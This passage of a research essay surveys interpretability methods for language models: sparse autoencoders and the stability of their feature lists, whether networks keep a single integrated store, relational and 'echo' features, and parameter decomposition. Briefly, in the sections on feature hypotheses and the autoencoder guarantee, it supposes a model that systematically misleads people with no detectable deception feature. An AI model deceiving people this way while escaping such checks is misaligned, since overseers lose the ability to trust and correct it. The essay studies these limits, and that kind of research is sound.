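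These results are less damaging than they first appear. The soft-frozen version produced the close match on most tests, and its directions could move more than "slightly" suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have 36% of its squared length in new, learned components. Autoencoders with completely random directions did clearly worse at rebuilding activations and changing facts. Even these learned something, because they could still train the other half of their weights. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the tests, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders. The tests do look too easy, since a largely random list can pass them.

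### Useful lists that aren't unique

Many users of sparse autoencoders no longer claim to have found a single correct list of a network's features. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a learned list as a useful way to divide up the activation space, and Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the list's size to suit the task.

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) directly measured how useful sparse autoencoders are. They gave GPT-2 Small sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the model should answer "Mary". Earlier research had found which properties of the sentence matter, including who receives the book, so they could build a reference list of features by hand. For "Mary receives the book", for example, they averaged the activations over all such sentences and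 subtracted the overall average. Some autoencoders were about as good as this reference list for changing the model's internal representation of the names.

This shows that a list can be good for a purpose without being unique. But the autoencoders that did this well were trained on sentences from the task itself, so the result gives little evidence about whether one list would work for all text. Makelov and colleagues also saw single concepts split into many entries.

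Conclusions drawn from a list can be more stable than the list itself. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied small networks that solve equations from physics. Lists from different seeds had an average similarity of only about 0.35 after matching. The paper also measured how localised the causal effects were, and that measure stayed stable even when the networks themselves were retrained. Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled entries from many runs, kept those that recurred most often, and briefly trained a new autoencoder starting from them. It was almost as accurate as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable entries. With further training, however, some entries became less stable again, so the less repeatable directions may help to rebuild the activations.

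Even a useful list of features can't give the guarantee that Elhage and colleagues hoped for, because if the list has no deception feature, running the same method with a different random seed might have produced one.

### Method, data or network?

When two searches return different lists, the network may have no fixed list, or it may have one that the searches failed to find. The training text could also cause the difference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no method can reliably separate them by rebuilding the activations alone. For example, if every legal citation in the training text is also in English, the activations on those citations contain only the sum of "citation" and "English", and one entry in the list can rebuild that sum as well as two.

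| Possible source | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| Method | It fails on artificial activations with known features, or another method gives more repeatable lists at the same accuracy |
| Data | New text in which the features occur separately makes the list change and settle |
| Network | Several sound methods agree on a plane but not on directions within it, or new text keeps requiring new entries |

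There is direct evidence that the method accounts for part of the failure. In Korznikov and colleagues' first experiment, BatchTopK missed nearly all of the features that TopK found in the same kind of artificial data, so the data contained enough information to find them. The difference between TopK and JumpReLU on GPT-2 also comes from the method. The evidence that the data contributes is more limited. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cho and colleagues in which autoencoders agreed more when trained on text the model itself had written, which suggests that ordinary training text is partly unsuitable.

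Gerasimov and colleagues also repeated their procedure on a version of GPT-2 with random weights. The stable entries almost disappeared, although the autoencoders could still score highly on how well descriptions fitted their entries. The method and the text are therefore not enough to produce the stable entries, which must also depend on something GPT-2 learned. This is the best evidence that at least part of the list is a fact about the network, although a stable entry may still be a compound.

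None of these experiments tests whether one list works for every input. Runs that differ only in their seeds train on the same text, so every run could produce the same list and that list could still fail on other kinds of text. A fixed list would fail in this way on the arbitrary labels for story characters described in the first section. Feng and Steinhardt's binding labels are less of a problem, because the model reuses the same few labels for new names, and a fixed list could include them. To test the claim, researchers would have to fix a list, apply it to stories, languages or tasks not used to make it, and see whether the error or the number of active entries rises. They would also need to compare any rise with the same method's results on artificial activations whose features do come from one list.

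## Whether feature-finding methods assume a single integrated store

Even if every sparse autoencoder returned the same list of features, the network might not use that list. A list shows everything a vector contains together, which makes it easy to assume that the network also brings everything together in one place. Dennett and Kinsbourne accused brain scientists of making a similar assumption about the brain, which they called the Cartesian Theater. The critics of feature-finding discussed below don't draw this comparison, but it helps to show what their objections have in common.

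### The charge

The charge against feature-finding methods goes like this:

1. The method describes each activation vector by one list of active features.
2. The list contains everything that the vector represents.
3. The network computes by reading the list.
4. So the method presupposes a place in the network where all the features are registered together.

The first premise is only a choice of description. Suppose we run two separate language models on the same text, concatenate their activation vectors and train a crosscoder on the result. The crosscoder returns one list of features, some of which may describe both models. But neither model receives the other's activations, so the single list exists only in the crosscoder.

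The second and third premises are claims about the network that could be false. Using an autoencoder to find a direction that makes text more cheerful doesn't depend on either premise. But both must be true for Elhage and colleagues' guarantee that no deception feature is at work, because the guarantee fails if the feature is missing from the list or if the computation bypasses the list.

Accepting both premises doesn't commit someone to one store for the whole network. A transformer with a grid of 50,000 activation vectors has 50,000 separate lists, one for each vector. And if each circuit (a group of weights that together do one job) reads only a few entries, nothing reads a whole list, so even a single vector is more like a collection of separate messages than an integrated store.

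### What a list of features leaves out

The features "duck" and "capybara" are both present whether a picture shows a duck perched on a capybara or a capybara perched on a duck. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) uses this example to show the limits of treating an activation as a "bag of features". This is the same problem as that of the red square and the blue circle, but adding more features to the bag can sometimes solve it.

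In one scheme they describe, the network multiplies the two animals' vectors by different fixed matrices before adding them:

$$r = Ax + By$$

Let *x* be the animal on top and *y* the one below. If duck is (1, 0, 0, 0) and capybara is (0, 1, 0, 0), *A* could leave a vector unchanged while *B* moves its first two numbers to the last two places. The sum *Ax* + *By* is then (1, 0, 0, 1) for a duck on a capybara and (0, 1, 1, 0) for a capybara on a duck. An autoencoder trained on enough varied scenes should find four entries that show which animal is on top: duck above, capybara above, duck below and capybara below.

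But the list is now twice as long, and nothing in it shows that "duck above" and "duck below" concern the same kind of animal. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features. They suggest looking for a single linear map that pairs many entries with their echoes. Finding one would be strong evidence that a network uses a scheme like this.

Entries for positions also fail when one vector has to represent two pairs. A duck on a capybara beside a heron on a turtle gives the same four entries as a duck on a turtle beside a heron on a capybara. To tell these scenes apart, the list needs entries for whole combinations, such as "duck on capybara". Wattenberg and Viégas calculate that *m* features can produce *m*² entries (a million for a thousand features) if a network multiplies vectors together, as in Smolensky's tensor product, and compresses the result into its ordinary activation space.

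Most of these combinations would be too rare to find. If "inspiring" and "architecture" each apply to one passage in a thousand, independently of each other, only one passage in a million is about inspiring architecture. Wattenberg and Viégas call features missed for this reason "dark matter". They see a possible sign of combinations in the list that Bricken and colleagues learned, which has separate entries for prepositions in scientific texts and prepositions in discussions of poetry. They describe their arguments as conjectural. The separate entries could equally have arisen because the autoencoder is trained to use fewer entries at a time.

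A relation can also lie between two vectors, so that neither contains it. When a model marks Bob and Rome with matching labels, the list at "Rome" might include "Rome" and "label 1", but it shows that Bob lives there only if we compare it with the list at "Bob". Wattenberg and Viégas describe a similar result for BERT, a language model from 2018. If *t*ᵢ and *t*ⱼ are the vectors for two words in a sentence, there is a fixed matrix *M* for which

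$$\lVert Mt_i - Mt_j\rVert^2 \approx \text{steps between the two words in the sentence's grammatical tree}$$

The squared distance between two words equals the number of steps between them in the tree if each step adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the others. Words three steps apart are then √3 apart in the activation space, and squaring this gives 3. Neither word's own list contains this distance. In cases like these, the second premise is false of any single vector, however long the list is. Wattenberg and Viégas propose training autoencoders on the differences between token vectors, which might find entries for relations.

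### Strong and weak feature hypotheses

The third premise, that the network computes by reading the list, depends on how strong a feature hypothesis we accept. The weak hypothesis is that networks represent many of their variables as directions in activation space. The strong one is that they represent all of them this way, and that each direction has a meaning we can state without describing the rest of the network. There is good evidence for the weak hypothesis, such as the replacement of "spider" with "ant" that changed a model's answer from 8 to 6. But even many such results wouldn't show that the network works only this way.

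One reason to doubt the strong version is that a system can know something without storing it explicitly. A chess program that chooses a move by searching millions of positions has a variable for the move, but it may have none for the reason, because the reason is the whole search. In fact, not all knowledge can be explicit. If a program looks up a stored rule for how knights move, something has to apply that rule, and if that takes another stored rule, the regress never ends. Dennett concluded that some knowledge must be tacit, meaning that it consists in what the system is disposed to do. Like the chess program's variable, a feature for Arabic shows the result, that the model has recognised Arabic, but not whether it did so from the alphabet or the grammar.

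Requiring each feature to have its own meaning causes another problem. A variable that counts how often a step has been repeated may correspond to nothing in the text, so it would be hard to name from the passages that activate it. A feature can also have a more general use than those passages suggest. For example, the circuit that chooses verbs might use it to determine that the subject is plural, even if the passages that activate it most strongly are all about hospital patients.

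Adding more entries to the list doesn't solve these problems. An autoencoder with one entry for every vector in its training data could rebuild each vector perfectly from a single active entry, but we would learn nothing about how the network works.

How much this matters depends on what the list is for. The weak hypothesis is enough for finding an example of deceptive planning, but proving that there is none requires the strong hypothesis or something close to it. A model might systematically mislead people without having any feature for deception, just as many animals behave as though they aimed to leave as many descendants as possible, though presumably very few represent that aim.

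### The cute bunny

Different circuits might also read different sets of features from the same vector. Interpretability researchers have debated an example in which a model represents a thousand animals using fifty attributes, such as size and furriness, with each animal's direction being a particular mixture of the attributes. Some circuits read the animals, for instance to recall what bunnies eat. Others read the attributes, perhaps to work out that a furry animal could cause an allergic reaction. Both kinds of feature are real, in the sense that the model uses them.

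An example with two attributes shows the difficulty. Let the directions for cute, furry and bunny be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). An unusually cute bunny is the bunny vector plus 0.2 times the cute vector, which gives (0.8, 0.8). Each circuit takes the dot product of this vector with the direction it reads.

| | Bunny | Cute | Furry | Sum of the listed features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the circuits read | 1.12 | 0.8 | 0.8 | (1.47, 1.70) |
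| Attributes only | not listed | 0.8 | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.8) |
| A bunny with extra cuteness | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | (0.8, 0.8) |

Adding up everything the circuits read gives about twice the real activation, because the bunny's cuteness and furriness are counted once under "bunny" and again under their own names. The last row rebuilds the activation exactly, and with fifty attributes it would be by far the shortest list. But it sets furriness to zero, although the allergy circuit reads 0.8. No list of values for all three features can both add up to the activation and match the values the circuits use.

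"Bunny" should count as a feature alongside its attributes, even though this model can't represent a bunny without making it furry. If we list only the attributes, every stored fact about bunnies will look like a circuit with fifty separate inputs, when it really has one. One could object that "bunny" is just our name for a common mixture of attributes, but that objection would also apply to the attributes, since each is a mixture of the network's units.

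The conflict disappears if the model has a separate direction for the name "bunny", at right angles to all the attributes, and the circuits that store facts read only that direction. How often language models use each arrangement is an open question. Related features tend to point in related directions, which makes this sort of overlap plausible. Where it occurs, the circuits share a vector but not a single list of features.

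### Features of the activations

Research on a single layer's activations may find patterns that later layers never use. Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025), in *Activation Space Interpretability May Be Doomed*, distinguish features of the activations, which help to summarise a set of vectors, from features of the model, which the model's own computations use. In one of their examples, a layer approximates *x*² with several ReLU units. Three units can do this exactly for the whole numbers from 0 to 3:

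$$h = \big(\text{ReLU}(x),\ \text{ReLU}(x-1),\ \text{ReLU}(x-2)\big), \qquad \text{output} = h_1 + 2h_2 + 2h_3$$

When *x* is 3, for example, *h* is (3, 2, 1) and the output is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. The next layer uses only the direction (1, 2, 2). As *x* rises from 0 to 3, the activations follow a bent line whose three segments run along (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). An autoencoder would probably find these three directions, and we might label them "above 0", "above 1" and "above 2". The labels would be accurate, but nothing later in the network uses those directions separately. We have to look at the next layer's weights to discover that (1, 2, 2) matters.

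The data can also contain patterns that the model ignores. If a model's two inputs always lie on a curve in a plane but the model treats them as independent, an autoencoder may still learn features for segments of the curve. A reader of the post pointed out that transcoders and crosscoders would do the same if the layer only rotated the plane, and Chughtai and Bushnaq agreed.

Other readers defended the search for features in activations. One suggested testing a feature by changing it and checking whether the output changes as expected. This rules out features that have no effect, but a direction that is merely close to one the model uses will also have some effect. Another reader argued that a list people can understand is valuable even if the model divides things up differently. If we know how "red square" and "red circle" each affect the answer, we can work out the effect of "red". Chughtai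 and Bushnaq replied that one could defend a list of individual unit values in the same way, since every feature is some combination of them. This seems right as a reply to anyone who claims to have found the model's own features, but it is less convincing against someone who only wants a list people can understand, because "red square" is much easier to understand than a thousand unit values.

A third defence is that a layer's activations contain all the information the model needs for its prediction. This is true of all the token positions together, since later layers have no other input, but not of the single vector that an autoencoder usually takes as input. Even activations that contain all the information might not show how later layers divide it up.

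Counting entries won't show how a model divides up what it represents either. With one colour and one shape, a list with a single entry for the combination is shorter than a list with two separate entries. With three colours and three shapes in every combination, listing them separately takes six entries, while listing the combinations takes nine. Chughtai and Bushnaq explain that the model may be using the longer list in both cases, though they accept that their argument isn't conclusive.

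### Dividing up the weights

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing a network's parameters into components according to the jobs they do, rather than listing what a vector contains. The components should add up to the original parameters. Each should be as simple as possible, and the network should need as few of them as possible to process any one input.

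The cute bunny shows what this approach gains. Suppose a weight matrix has two outputs, one for "eats hay" and one for "allergy risk":

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Each component reads along one direction and writes along another. Given the cute bunny, the first component reads 1.12 and the second reads 0.8, the same values the circuits use. The components must sum to the weights, but the values they read don't have to sum to the activation, so nothing is counted twice.

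The same matrix has other splits, however. For example,

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0.8\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

which reads cute and furry instead of bunny and furry. To choose between splits, the method checks what we can remove. If the text is about what bunnies eat, only the first output matters. We can then drop the second component of the first split, but the second split needs both of its components.

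Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) say in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that the original version of the method took too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings to be practical. Their replacement tests the components by removing random combinations of those that an input doesn't seem to need. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) instead search for the removals that do the most damage, a method they call adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. The choice of removals matters because components can cancel each other out. If two components add 5 and −5 to the same output, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one does serious damage. A thousand components have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations, so random trials can easily miss the harmful ones.

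The test also discourages duplicates. Suppose the method learned two full-strength copies of the allergy component, one for bunnies and one for cats. Given a bunny, the cat copy should be unnecessary, so the output should be the same with or without it. But the cat copy responds to the same furriness, so keeping it would double the output. This protects VPD against feature splitting. Autoencoders lack this protection because they can switch each copy off when it isn't needed.

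Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They report that VPD balanced accuracy against the number of active components better than transcoders did, with less feature splitting, and that its components were about as easy to interpret. Components in the attention layers usually spanned several heads. For example, two components together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". The researchers also used the components to rewrite by hand part of how the model predicts emotions.

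The post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes its method, VPD, as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", but a test on larger models was less encouraging. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) compared VPD with their own method on one weight matrix from each of three models, with up to 8 billion parameters. A language model was given four passages on which a component was active and one passage from a different component, and had to pick the odd one out. For Gemma 2 2B, it succeeded 20% of the time with VPD's components, which is no better than guessing, and 62% of the time with theirs. VPD's components also overlapped far more in their activity (0.44 against 0.03). This is a narrow test, but it suggests that VPD needs changes before it works well on models of this size.

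Cao and colleagues got their better result partly by reintroducing the list of features. Their method learns a sparse list of activation features and gives each feature one component of the weight matrix, which is active only when the feature is. If the list has entries for animals but none for furriness, no single feature can activate the allergy component, and the method would need a copy of it for every furry animal. The components still have their own reading directions, so the method doesn't require every circuit to read directions from the list. Its success shows that assuming a list makes the search easier, which could be true whether or not the network has one.

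VPD itself assumes that the network is modular, with different parts active on different inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues take this for granted, since otherwise there would be no separate parts to find. We also can't learn what a network is about from its weights alone. A reader of Chughtai and Bushnaq's post observed that we could know every weight of a classifier that separates A from B and still not know whether it is safe, because that depends on what A and B are.

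### Which methods could find that there is no single store?

An autoencoder returns a list of features for almost any data, so it is poorly suited to discovering that a network has no common list. A poor or unstable list may result from flaws in the method rather than the lack of a common one. Other methods make different assumptions.

A linear probe tests for one named property at a time, so it doesn't assume a complete list of properties. But it can find the wrong version of the property. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a layer that adds a transformed copy of the previous word's vector to the current word's vector. A probe for toxic language trained on harmless words that follow toxic ones will learn the direction for "the previous word was toxic". The probe may predict well, but removing its direction might hardly change the model's output, which may depend more on the direction for "this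 word is toxic".

Researchers who intervene on a named variable, as in the swap of 21 for 63 partway through Claude's arithmetic, must first guess what the network stores. A flexible enough search for the place or direction to change can succeed by accident, even in a network with random weights, so the swap also has to work on new arithmetic problems. But the method can show that two answers rely on separate copies of the same number if changing one copy alters only one of the answers.

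The Jacobian lens assumes that the contents worth finding correspond to words and have a consistent average effect on the output. All the directions it finds are therefore connected, by construction, to what the model writes. It can show that a model performs a task without using these directions, but it would miss a second store whose effects depend entirely on context.

| Method | What it assumes | What would count against a single store |
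|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Each vector is a sum of a few listed directions | New text keeps requiring new entries, but this is only indirect evidence |
| Linear probe | The researcher has named the right property | The same property needs a different probe in each place |
| Intervention on a named variable | The researcher has guessed the right variable | Changing one copy affects one use and not another |
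| Jacobian lens | Contents correspond to words with a consistent average effect | Some tasks continue normally when the contents change |
| Parameter decomposition | A few removable components are enough for each input | Groups of components never use each other's results |

Some of these methods have found disunity, so they don't guarantee a unified answer. After a swap, Claude named the wrong language but went on writing Spanish. Bogdan and Lindsey's probe read a trait from a copy that the model couldn't use to answer a direct question.

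Parameter decomposition could in principle give a more complete picture, because its components show which results the network passes from one part to another. Cao and colleagues score each pair of components by how strongly one writes along the direction that the other reads, on inputs where both are active. If we had these scores for a whole model, groups of components that exchange nothing with other groups would be evidence of separate stores. A small set of directions that a large share of the components read would be evidence of something like a workspace.
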